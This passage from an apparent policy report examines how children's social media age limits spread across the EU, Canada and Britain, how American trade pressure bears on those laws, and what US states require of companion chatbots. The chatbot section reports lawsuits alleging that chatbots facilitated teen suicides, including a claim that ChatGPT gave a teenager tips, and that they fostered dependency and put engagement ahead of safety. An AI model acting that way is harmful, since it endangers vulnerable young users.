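Shared worries explain the form of the British restriction less well. Less than three weeks before the announcement, ministers were expected to curb particular features and leave under-16s on the platforms, which would have answered many of the same complaints. Instead, they chose to ban accounts for under-16s and described the policy as Australia's. Without that example, a government in a hurry would have had to design and defend a ban from scratch, and it might well have chosen the curbs on features.

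## The EU KIDS Act and Canada's design-based bill

EU member states cannot copy Australia as freely as Britain can, because EU law already covers how platforms must protect children. Several planned age limits anyway, and in September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an EU-wide limit in the EU KIDS Act. In June 2026, Canada's government had introduced a bill that would bar under-16s from social media unless a platform can show that it is safe enough for them. Both proposals combine an age limit with safety-by-design duties, so they help test Perrino's conclusion that governments generally prefer design duties to full bans.

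### What member states can do alone

The main EU law on children's online safety, the Digital Services Act, sets no minimum age for social media. Since 2024, its Article 28 has required online platforms that children can use, except small platforms, to give children a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission explained this requirement in July 2025 in more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines, which Galissaire (2026) describes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* The guidelines recommend, for example, making children's accounts private by default.

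The Commission itself enforces the Act against the largest platforms. In April 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough about under-13s on Instagram and Facebook. A few months earlier, it had reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

Member states have traditionally controlled other parts of child protection. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that judging which media content is unsuitable for children counts as cultural policy, which is a national matter. But a government that wants its own rules for online services has to notify the Commission of the draft and wait before adopting it, and the wait can be longer if the Commission is proposing a law on the same subject. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* that the Commission has put national age limits on hold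 for 12 months to avoid overlap with the KIDS Act.

The hold has not stopped every government. Austria's law has been delayed until July 2027, which the government says it greatly regrets, and Denmark wants to be able to apply its own minimum age until the EU law takes effect. Greece still expects its law to start in January 2027. Germany is still drafting one, and the Commission has to rule on France's for a second time in mid-December.

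### How the question reached Brussels

France was one of the first countries to raise this at the European level. Just over two weeks after an announcement by President Emmanuel Macron, 21 ministers from 13 member states called the existing law insufficient and demanded action "now" in a joint op-ed, according to interface, a think tank.

The European Parliament was moving the same way. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025) reported that its consumer protection committee wanted an EU-wide minimum age of 16. On 26 November 2025, the full Parliament passed a resolution on protecting children online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025).

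That was two weeks before Australia's law took effect, so those who voted knew that Australia had passed it but could not have known how well it would work. The Jakarta Post's *EU moves closer to kicking kids off social media* (2026) presents the demands from Denmark and Greece as a response to Australia, and Euronews (2026) described Europe's national bans as following the Australian precedent. But Denmark had announced its plan in October 2025, when the Australian law had not yet produced any results.

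The Commission then consulted a panel of experts, which met three times between March and June 2026 and spent parts of two meetings on national policies. The panel's July report proposed an EU-wide threshold of 13 but would have let member states add stricter limits above it. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons objected that platforms could then face different age limits, exemptions and checks in 27 countries. The Commission chose a single age instead, and its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* gives harmonising "diverging national rules" as a reason.

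### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published its draft on 17 September 2026. KIDS stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy" (Wery, 2026, *KIDS Act*). The draft has more than 40 articles, but press coverage focused on Article 6, which sets the age for opening an account. The table combines details from Dreyer and Galissaire.

| Age | Access to social networks and video-sharing platforms |
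|---|---|
| Under 13 | No accounts. From the age of 3, children can use video services designed for them through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day, with search and recommendations switched off |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent or guardian sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account without a parent's permission, with safety-by-design protections |

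Parents of 13- and 14-year-olds would approve new contacts in advance. They could shorten the one-hour daily limit but not extend it. Dreyer describes it as a limit on the use of a service, so a child with mini accounts on three platforms could apparently spend three hours a day across them.

The age limit applies to services with features that the Commission considers risky, including livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, and designs that encourage heavy use. Dreyer points out that every widely used platform has at least one of these features. Small services get no exemption, and the Commission could add to the list.

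Platforms would have six months to work out which existing users are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age they could not establish. This is stricter than Australian practice, which let many children keep their accounts because no platform had asked their age. But like Australia's rules, the draft sets no age limit for watching videos without an account. It also leaves out messaging services, where, as Dreyer notes, children face much of the risk of unwanted contact.

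The longest part of the draft deals with design. Its protections would apply to every user until the service establishes that they are over 18, so an adult who declines an age check would get the children's version. Article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive use by minors, and it names techniques such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks, rewards for posting, and notifications meant to pull a child back. Minors' profiles would be private, with location, camera and microphone off. Similar duties would cover games, app stores and AI chatbots.

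Services would have to verify the age of anyone who opens a new account. For existing accounts, they could estimate age from, for instance, when the user joined or whether a credit card is on file. According to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026), app stores and online services would have to use an EU age verification app that the Commission unveiled in April. The Commission says that the app stores no identity documents or biometric data. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects that adults would still need identity documents and a smartphone to open an account. The industry association CCIA Europe complains that the Commission has postponed setting the technical and security standards, so it is asking people to trust a system whose design nobody knows.

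### Making platforms prove that they are safe

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the proposal as "reversing the burden of proof" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). Regulators normally have to show that a company has broken a rule. Under the KIDS Act, very large platforms would have to show the Commission that their services are safe for minors, and large platforms would have to do so before launching them.

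Each very large platform would submit a compliance plan to the Commission and to an independent auditor. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the auditor would also examine any new product or service, and that the Commission could order corrections based on the auditor's report. Investigations would have to end within 90 days. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 10 per cent under British law.

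These rules could shorten delays like those that have slowed enforcement in Australia. An audit before launch could catch a facial scan that lets children retry until they pass. It is less likely to establish whether a service is good for a 15-year-old, because it is much easier to check that a feed has stopping points than to measure how the feed affects its users.

### One age for 27 countries

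The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, over a directive, which each state writes into its own law. National governments used to control this field, but Dreyer explains that the Commission can base the draft on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market because the draft regulates almost only the design of services, not their content. Member states would have few ways to deviate from the regulation.

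When American states preempted local smoking rules, they stopped cities from being stricter. The KIDS Act would likewise stop Spain from setting an age limit above 15, but it would also oblige Estonia to apply a limit its government opposes. Estonia could not block the Act alone, because the Council, where the member states vote, can pass internal-market laws by qualified majority.

EU governments have started to argue over how much freedom they will keep to set their own rules. At a Council meeting on 20 November, most said an age limit was necessary, but Spain and Sweden wanted the right to set a higher one and Germany favoured 13. Luxembourg's minister, Elisabeth Margue, asked for quick adoption of the act to prevent fragmented rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026).

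Ministers disagreed more about the mini accounts. Austria argued that they could shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands argued that children with less parental support would lose out. Poland and Denmark wanted a clear limit of 15 without exceptions. Germany praised the graduated approach, and Italy wanted an even larger role for families. Adults would also have to prove online that they have custody of the child, and no digital system for doing so exists.

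In early December, Parliament and the Council were still working out their positions. Ireland, which chairs the Council's negotiations, had circulated a first set of changes that left the age limit and other hard questions for later, as Meineck (2026) reports in *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen*. The most striking addition is a curfew, under which social media and video platforms would have to shut for at least eight hours a night to anyone who has not proved that they are over 18. Britain also plans a night-time closure, but 16- and 17-year-olds could switch it off. Ireland may have taken the idea from Britain, although the Commission had already told services in its own draft to take night hours into account.

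Another Irish addition would matter more for policy diffusion. It would require platforms with recommendation systems to use anonymised data to evaluate how their protective measures affect young people's safety and mental health. The findings should be treated with caution because the companies would be assessing themselves. But other governments could still learn something from the evaluations about children's wellbeing, on which Australia's first year produced almost no evidence.

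### Estonia's case against bans

Estonia is the only member state that has repeatedly and clearly opposed the age limit. Its education minister, Kristina Kallas, argued in April 2026 that children would "very quickly find a way" round a ban, according to JURIST's *EU Commission announces age-based restrictions for minors across social media platforms* (2026). She wanted governments and companies to take responsibility for the harm instead of leaving children to regulate themselves. At the November meeting, the culture minister, Heidy Purga, said that bans could create a false sense of security and that some children find support and understanding only online.

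Australian evidence supports parts of this case. Most children there did stay on the platforms, but most of those who kept accounts had not needed to get around the law, so better enforcement might reduce their number. The warning about false security also has some support, because the share of Australian parents who did not know their children were using social media rose after the law began. Kallas's point about responsibility is weaker against the KIDS Act, which would fine companies, not children.

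Neither minister's reported remarks mention Australia. Kallas spoke after the Australian regulator exposed weak age checks in March, so she could have drawn on that finding. But people have long expected teenagers to get round such rules, so Estonia's refusal may have had nothing to do with Australia's results, even though some of them support it.

### Canada's bargain with the platforms

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require social media and AI chatbot services to identify risks of harm, take measures against some of them and build in age-appropriate features, according to the government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties. In *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the government justifies the duties by arguing that services should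 be responsible for the risks because they design the algorithms that spread harmful content.

By default, the bill also bars under-16s from having accounts. A service could later apply for an exemption, which the regulator would grant only if the service's safeguards were strong enough, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. A platform can therefore escape the ban by improving its design.

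Unlike a simple ban, this gives companies a reason to make their services safer. A platform that has permanently lost its 14-year-old users gains little by designing for them, but in Canada it could regain them. The KIDS Act creates a weaker version of the same incentive, because a service with none of the listed risky features would fall outside the age limit. To qualify, however, a platform would have to give up profiling-based recommendations and much else that its business depends on, whereas Canada's regulator could accept a less drastic change.

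The bill's effect depends on how strict the regulator is about exempting platforms. Canada will in practice have a ban like Australia's if no large platform ever qualifies for an exemption, and the age limit will mean little if most qualify easily. The Next Web's *Canada wants to ban under-16s from social media* says Australia's trouble enforcing its ban shows that the hard part comes after the law has passed. UNICEF Canada prefers the bill's flexible approach to a "blanket age ban" but criticises the bill for not giving young people a say, according to LawNow's *A partial social media ban*. The House of Commons and the Senate must both approve the bill before it becomes law.

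In February 2024, before Australia had a law, an earlier Canadian government introduced Bill C-63, which would also have created a Digital Safety Commission and required services to protect children through their design. It never passed. The 2026 bill mainly added coverage of chatbots and an account ban with the same age limit as Australia's. The design duties therefore did not come from Australia and may have been Canada's own idea, but the age limit seems to be borrowed from there.

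### Pressure from below

National plans preceded the EU proposal, but they could have made an EU law less likely. In their 2006 study of American antismoking laws, Shipan and Volden described two opposite ways in which local laws can affect a higher government. In the snowball effect, local laws show that a policy is workable and popular, give campaigners experience, and leave businesses with a patchwork of rules that a single law could replace. In the pressure valve effect, the cities that care most about smoking adopt their own rules, so their residents and politicians have less reason to demand a state law.

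The EU fits the snowball pattern much better. Denmark asked for a stricter EU law, and ministers from 13 countries had jointly called for action. If national plans had relieved the pressure, the governments furthest ahead should have lost interest in an EU law. The Commission cited the patchwork as a reason to legislate. It also had a large staff and an enforcement system already in place under the Digital Services Act, which made it resemble the more professional state legislatures, where the snowball was more common.

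The American comparison is imperfect, though, because local smoking laws were already in force and visibly working when states adopted similar ones. In October, Perrino counted eleven countries that had passed or implemented a restriction, and none of them belongs to the EU. The governments that took the question to the EU could show that an age limit was popular, but they had no results from their own countries.

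The 12-month hold has also added to the pressure for an EU law, because a government that cannot yet apply its own law has a strong reason to want the EU's soon. Some governments may hurry to get their own laws in place first, as North Carolina's local governments did before preemption. Greece's January start date would fit that pattern, but it could just as well reflect a timetable Greece had already set.

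### Do governments prefer design duties to bans?

The November debate only partly supports Perrino's claim. The ministers broadly approved of safety by design, and most also wanted an age limit. The Dutch representative, Carola van Rijnsoever, accepted that a limit restricts freedom but argued that access had to be restricted while social media was unsafe for children. On that view, the two policies belong together, with the age limit as a stopgap until the design duties work. Canada's exemption sets out a procedure based on much the same idea.

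Only Estonia clearly wanted to regulate platforms without an age limit. The Commission proposed mini accounts instead of a full ban, as Perrino would predict, but several governments want to remove the mini accounts and bar everyone under 15. Britain had seemed ready to settle for curbs on features, but it chose both a ban and design rules. Governments that can choose between age limits and design rules mostly seem to adopt both.

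Interest in design duties is older than the Australian law, so Australia's results cannot have created it. Britain's design code dates from 2020, the Digital Services Act from 2022 and Canada's first bill from early 2024. An Australian parliamentary committee also recommended a duty of care in 2024. Von der Leyen said in May 2026 that an age limit would not remove platforms' responsibility for safety, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen signals sweeping restrictions to shield children from online harms* (2026). By then the Commission had been enforcing the existing duties for some time.

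The results may have strengthened the case for adding design duties to an age limit. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, the EU's expert panel pointed to Australia and warned that blanket bans "may be less effective than often assumed". The magazine also reports that as many as 85 per cent of young Australians had circumvented the ban, which matches the share of under-16s in the BMJ study who were still using the platforms by any means.

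The panel's warning is the best evidence of practical learning in the EU, but it had a limited effect. Two months later, the Commission proposed an age for independent accounts above the panel's threshold of 13. Emulation and the policy's popularity better explain the age limits in both the EU and Canada. If the Act passes over Estonia's objections, Estonia will have an age limit through coercion. The coercion would be mild because Estonia agreed to the voting rules and can still bargain over the text.

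## American pressure on foreign online-safety laws

Most of the companies that online-safety laws regulate are American. The United States can put pressure on the EU, Britain and Australia by taxing their exports and refusing visas to their officials, and its courts can decline to collect fines imposed under these laws. It has no authority over those governments like the EU's over Estonia, which accepted voting rules that allow the EU to impose an age limit on it. By December 2026, American threats had clearly changed tax policy in at least one country, but there was very little evidence that they had stopped or weakened a child-safety law.

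### Tariffs and Section 301

The main instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), who runs American trade policy for the president, investigate foreign practices and retaliate against them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), USTR must respond if a practice breaks a trade agreement, or if it is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce. USTR may choose whether to respond if the practice is merely "unreasonable or discriminatory". Commerce includes services, so a rule for social media companies can fall under Section 301.

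The U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) must announce an investigation, ask the foreign government for consultations and take comments. It normally has 12 months to decide. It can then impose tariffs, withdraw trade concessions, or negotiate an agreement in which the other government ends the practice or compensates the United States.

Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Donald Trump had imposed under emergency powers. *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes how the administration turned to Section 301 to rebuild them. USTR can move much faster than the law requires. USTR took 82 days to find that 60 economies were doing too little about goods made with forced labour, and the resulting tariffs took effect hours after they were announced.

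In July 2026, a group of American lawmakers asked Trump to use the same power against two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation into the "ROBBING" of American companies, and predicted that the EU would face "a substantial TARIFF" and that the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

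USTR does not seem to have opened that investigation. In August, Covington wrote only that USTR "may initiate" one, and the Congressional Research Service's list of investigations, updated on 2 November, did not include it. On 25 November, USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity. Feng (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported proposed tariffs of 15 per cent for the EU and up to 18 per cent for Malaysia and Indonesia. The EU's rate matches the ceiling it agreed with the US in July 2025, so it includes no obvious penalty for digital rules.

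The administration has also tied existing tariffs to digital rules. In October 2026 it repeated a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The steel tariffs were 50 per cent at the start of December, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026). A steel tariff is a clever form of pressure because it hurts companies and workers outside the tech industry, who may then lobby their own governments to give way.

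Brazil's experience shows that the United States acts on some of its threats. Since July 2026 Brazil has faced a 25 per cent American tariff, with many exemptions, after an investigation that covered digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, corruption and deforestation. Because the investigation covered so many complaints, it is impossible to say how much of the tariff is a response to digital rules.

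### Visas, Congress and trade agreements

The United States has put pressure on individuals too. In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. The best known was Thierry Breton, who had championed the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner but had left office in 2024. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The law was already in force, but serving officials could see from the ban that they might face personal consequences for enforcing it.

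A month earlier Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, to give his committee an interview. He was mainly concerned with her efforts to have content removed worldwide. In 2024, for example, she tried to make X hide footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere, but later dropped the case. Jordan's committee has no practical way to compel a foreign official who lives abroad to testify, and Australia's age limit took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

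Trade agreements could restrict governments more firmly, but their digital clauses have mostly dealt with money and data. In October 2025, Malaysia promised not to levy discriminatory digital taxes or make American social media companies pay into a domestic fund. Indonesia agreed in a July 2025 framework to drop tariffs on digital products. Britain's trade deal of May 2025 changed neither its digital services tax nor its Online Safety Act. None of these commitments concerns the minimum age for opening an account.

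### Taxes, competition, content and children

Most of this pressure targets policies other than online safety. Digital services taxes, which governments charge on the revenue of large internet companies, have drawn the most explicit threats. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. His first administration investigated such taxes in 11 jurisdictions in 2019 and 2020, then suspended its tariffs while governments negotiated an international alternative.

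The announced investigation of EU fines and the warning about steel concern competition law. Breton's visa ban and Jordan's request concern rules about what people may post. None of these measures specifically targeted an age limit.

The Digital Services Act contains both the EU's content rules and the Article 28 duty to protect children. If American pressure made the European Commission stop enforcing the Act altogether, children would lose that protection even if no US official had objected to it.

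USTR would also find it hard to argue that a foreign government is unreasonable for requiring age checks as such. Many Republican-led states require them for pornography, with the US Supreme Court's approval.

### The American case and the reply

The most principled American objection to these laws is that they threaten free speech. American law protects much speech that other democracies restrict, and a company that must satisfy the strictest country may remove material everywhere. Critics of the administration share some of this concern. In an article on Techdirt's *online safety act* page, Paige Collings and Jillian York argue that Britain's under-16 ban will make users of all ages prove their age and cut children off from educational videos and distant friends.

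Another objection is that these laws reach companies with no staff, servers or property in the country that passed them. A small American forum can have duties under British law because some people in Britain visit it, even if it never chose to do business there. If every country made similar demands, a website run by a few people would have to follow nearly 200 sets of rules.

American officials and industry groups also complain that the fines fall mostly on American firms. *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls the EU's fines "resource-extractive" and says that 25 members of the House had urged the White House to act. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* also objects that other countries have copied the Digital Markets Act. On that view, retaliating against the EU could discourage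 other governments from following it, which would be using coercion to stop a policy from spreading.

The pattern of fines is real, but it could reflect either discrimination against American firms or a focus on the largest platforms. Of the six large companies that Superville and Binkley list as "gatekeepers" under the Act, five are American, and the sixth is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A law aimed at the biggest platforms would produce that list whether or not it was meant to single out American firms. The Commission rejects the charge of discrimination. The charge is weaker still against age limits, since Australia's covers TikTok and the Australian-owned Kick.

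Supporters of these laws usually answer the complaint about jurisdiction by arguing that a government may regulate services offered to its residents, wherever the provider is based. Car makers must meet the safety standards of each country where they sell cars. American states apply the same principle online. In 2024, Texas sued Pornhub's Montreal-based owner for failing to check the ages of Texans.

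The comparison with cars works well for a company that sells advertising or charges customers in a country, but less well for a website that is simply accessible there. The obvious compromise is for the country to block the site, and even the American lawyer who has fought British regulation hardest accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to do that.

### Ofcom and 4chan

That lawyer is Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan, an American message board with anonymous users and very little moderation. Ofcom's first fine under Britain's Online Safety Act was against 4chan, which had not shared its assessment of the risks on its site. 4chan's fines reached a total of £520,000 in 2026, after Ofcom found that the site had also failed to keep children away from pornography. 4chan refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as he had before,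 according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. The judge dismissed the case but commented on what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect its fine. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes these comments at length. 4chan says it has no presence outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the fine. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties even if the Constitution doesn't protect the conduct.

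Byrne treats this as a victory, and in practice it may be one, but the court did not decide whether the British fine violates the First Amendment. It said only that 4chan could raise the argument "if indeed Plaintiffs are correct in their constitutional claims". The point about penalties could matter more in the long run, because it would also help a pornography site that had no free-speech defence.

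Most of the providers Ofcom has fined, including 4chan, haven't paid. By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, according to a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total.

Griffiths gives several reasons for Ofcom's low collection rate on fines. Ofcom began with small, risky services, nearly all of them overseas. Some had registered in places that require little information about a company's owners, so it is hard to find anyone to pursue. Large technology companies usually have property in Britain that bailiffs could seize, and he expects them to be more likely to pay. The low collection rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Ofcom fined Meta or Google.

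A law can change companies' conduct even when its fines go unpaid. Ofcom told MPs on 20 October that four of the 11 providers had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged, according to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). In September, Ofcom fined a pornography company £730,000 and announced that its site had introduced age checks. The company cannot have paid in full by the date of Griffiths's letter, because the fine was more than five times the total Ofcom had collected by then.

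Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Some of the others may have ignored Ofcom without saying so, but open defiance appears rare based on his figures.

Ofcom's remaining option is a court order that cuts off a site's income or blocks it in Britain. Under current law, it cannot obtain one just because a company hasn't paid a fine. If a site adds age checks or blocks British visitors, it is no longer breaching its duties, and the fine becomes very hard to collect. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might allow such orders for non-payment alone. Byrne replied that users could use a VPN to get around any block.

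So far, the limited reach of British law has been the obstacle in this dispute, and American courts would have been reluctant to collect Ofcom's fines under any president. Congress could add deliberate pressure. The GRANITE Act, a bill before both chambers that Byrne supports, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over orders that restrict speech. The HOMEFRONT Act, in the House, would do much the same. If either became law, Ofcom would risk a lawsuit as well as an unpaid fine each time it wrote to an American website.

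### Would voters accept the cost?

A government's ability to resist tariffs depends partly on whether voters would blame it for them. ThinkLabour, a Labour-aligned British policy group, tested this in a survey experiment, which Jitendra (2026) reported in November in *Tariffs and conditions apply*. The researchers first asked people which online harms to adults worried them most. Scams and fraud came top, followed by false information. They then asked each person whether the government should act on the harm they had chosen.

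Before answering, some randomly chosen groups of respondents read about a possible bad consequence, such as tariffs or losing access to social media companies, while a control group read no warning. Support was extremely high in the control group. It was lower among those who read a warning, but a majority of them still wanted the government to act. Support fell further when people read that action would raise the cost of living, though they were still more likely than not to favour action. Women supported action more than men did, but were less willing to accept tariffs.

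The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the warnings probably caused the drop in support. The high initial support is less informative because each person was answering about a problem they had just chosen as serious. Participants also only read about a tariff, which is much easier than losing a job to one, and no company was advertising against the policy.

The experiment did not test child-safety laws. They may well keep their support better than rules about harms to adults, because support for them starts high. But that is a guess, and an age limit that also locked people out of their own accounts might lose support quickly.

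### Which laws changed under pressure?

The clearest case of successful coercion involved Canada's digital services tax. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax, days before the first payments were due. Canada cancelled it two days later, and talks resumed. This case meets the demanding standard that Simmons and colleagues set, because it is known who applied the pressure, what they wanted and how the pressure worked. Canada had kept the tax through years of American objections, so it is very unlikely to have dropped the tax that weekend without the pressure.

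A year later, the same Canadian government that had given way to Washington on the tax introduced a bill to bar under-16s from social media by default. It may have expected less American resistance to a child-safety law, or thought the policy mattered more at home than the tax did.

| Target | American pressure | Position by December 2026 | Did pressure change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks | Dropped in June 2025 | Yes |
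| Possible EU digital tax | Threat of a 100% tariff | Still under discussion | Perhaps its design |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Steel tariffs and an announced investigation | In force, with a large fine in July 2026 | No public sign |
| EU child-safety rules | Threats against the Digital Services Act as a whole | Stricter KIDS Act proposed | No sign |
| Australia's age limit | Request to question the regulator | In force, with higher fines proposed | No sign |
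| Britain's Online Safety Act | Bills in Congress | In force, with most fines unpaid | Not shown, since jurisdiction explains most of the weak enforcement |
| Malaysia's age limit | Tariffs and a trade agreement on other subjects | Postponed to January 2027 | Probably not |

The EU's debate about a digital tax suggests that American pressure can change a policy without ending it. In October, Yicai reported that the EU was considering a tax on all large companies to avoid singling out American ones and angering the White House. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, reported that by late November European leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital levy.

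Several governments became stricter on child safety while the American threats continued. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act less than two months after Trump announced his investigation. Britain moved from opposing an age limit to laying regulations for one before Parliament. Brazil's child-safety law took effect in March 2026, during the American investigation that ended in tariffs. These governments might have gone further without the pressure, but none visibly retreated.

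Malaysia retreated for a while, but companies' refusal to check identity documents explains the delay better than any known action by the US government. A platform that leaves a country loses its users and revenue there, so a company's threat to leave is most believable from a small site or in a small market. The four fined services that blocked British visitors gave up little, and British children can no longer reach them without a VPN, which is close to what the law intended. A large platform would lose far more by leaving Britain. But a state can impose a tariff at no cost to the platform, because importers and foreign exporters pay for it.

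Successful coercion may also leave little trace. A regulator rarely announces a fine it decided not to impose, and a government that drops an idea early may never publish a draft. Small countries that depend heavily on the American market have the most reason to keep quiet. The public evidence supports coercion as an explanation for Canada's tax decision, and possibly for the design of the EU's tax, but not for any government's choice about children's accounts.

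## Rules on AI chatbots used by children

While the US federal government fought foreign rules for American platforms, US states were writing their own rules for AI. Many of these rules concern companion chatbots, AI systems built or used for ongoing, personal conversation. In October 2025, California passed Senate Bill 243, the first broad law on children's use of companion chatbots. At least ten more states had passed a chatbot law by the summer of 2026. Other countries moved more slowly. Writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found that very few had proposed legislation on AI companions.

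### From lawsuits to a law

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the plaintiffs allege that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety.

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). His parents sued OpenAI that August. The case probably helped SB 243 pass but cannot have inspired it, because the bill was already before an Assembly committee in July.

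That July version was stricter than the final law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, it required companies to get regular outside audits and to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Trade groups opposed the bill, and legislators dropped both provisions before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

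The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by its abilities. It is an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that keep to the game, and simple voice assistants. It has four main parts:

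- A company must disclose that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled.
- It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in crisis to a helpline.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement.
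- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The third part applies only when a company knows a user is a minor. SB 243 does not require companies to check ages, so a company that never asks users their age has few duties towards minors.

That same month, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. *California's AI laws are setting national trend* (Maclachlan, 2025) reports that he said the bill could effectively bar children from using AI tools. Newsom has also said repeatedly that he does not want to alienate the AI industry, much of which is based in California. Fear of losing firms may therefore have influenced the veto, which would make it a rare sign of competition for firms affecting children's online safety rules.

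### Which states followed

In June 2026, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed eleven states with chatbot laws, including California and New York. Hawaii's governor signed another soon afterwards, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026). Ten of these twelve states acted after California, but New York passed its companion chatbot law before California did, earlier in 2025.

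Many other proposals had not become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Arizona's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Washington's law copied the most from California's, judging by the texts in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). Its definition repeats California's almost word for word but leaves out the phrase about social needs. Its exemption for video games lists the same forbidden topics. It goes further than California's law by requiring hourly reminders for minors that the chatbot is not human and measures to prevent any chatbot from claiming to be human.

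Oregon seems to have combined California's model with New York's. Its self-harm protocol, three-hour break reminders and right to sue resemble California's. But Oregon's law covers only systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's definition mentions memory and unprompted contact, while California's does not.

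It is less clear which text Idaho's drafters worked from. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) shares California's "misled to believe" test, three-hour interval and wording on sexual content. It also forbids companies from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals", the idea that California had dropped from its own bill, SB 243. Idaho's drafters may have used an early version of that bill or another document that kept the clause.

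### Who carried the text between states

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared Idaho's bill with five others. All six were structured like Oregon's law, but they limited when victims could sue and required companies to treat users as minors only in narrow circumstances. Five of the bills also exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude popular products from Meta and Google. Five of the six states later enacted a chatbot law, although Nebraska did so through a different bill.

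Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative testified for Idaho's, according to KIVI-TV. A campaigner at the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists give legislators complete bills. An industry representative said he had seen no model bill and that Google had just been consistent about what it wanted. The bills' similar exemptions make some coordination likely, but they do not show who wrote the bills.

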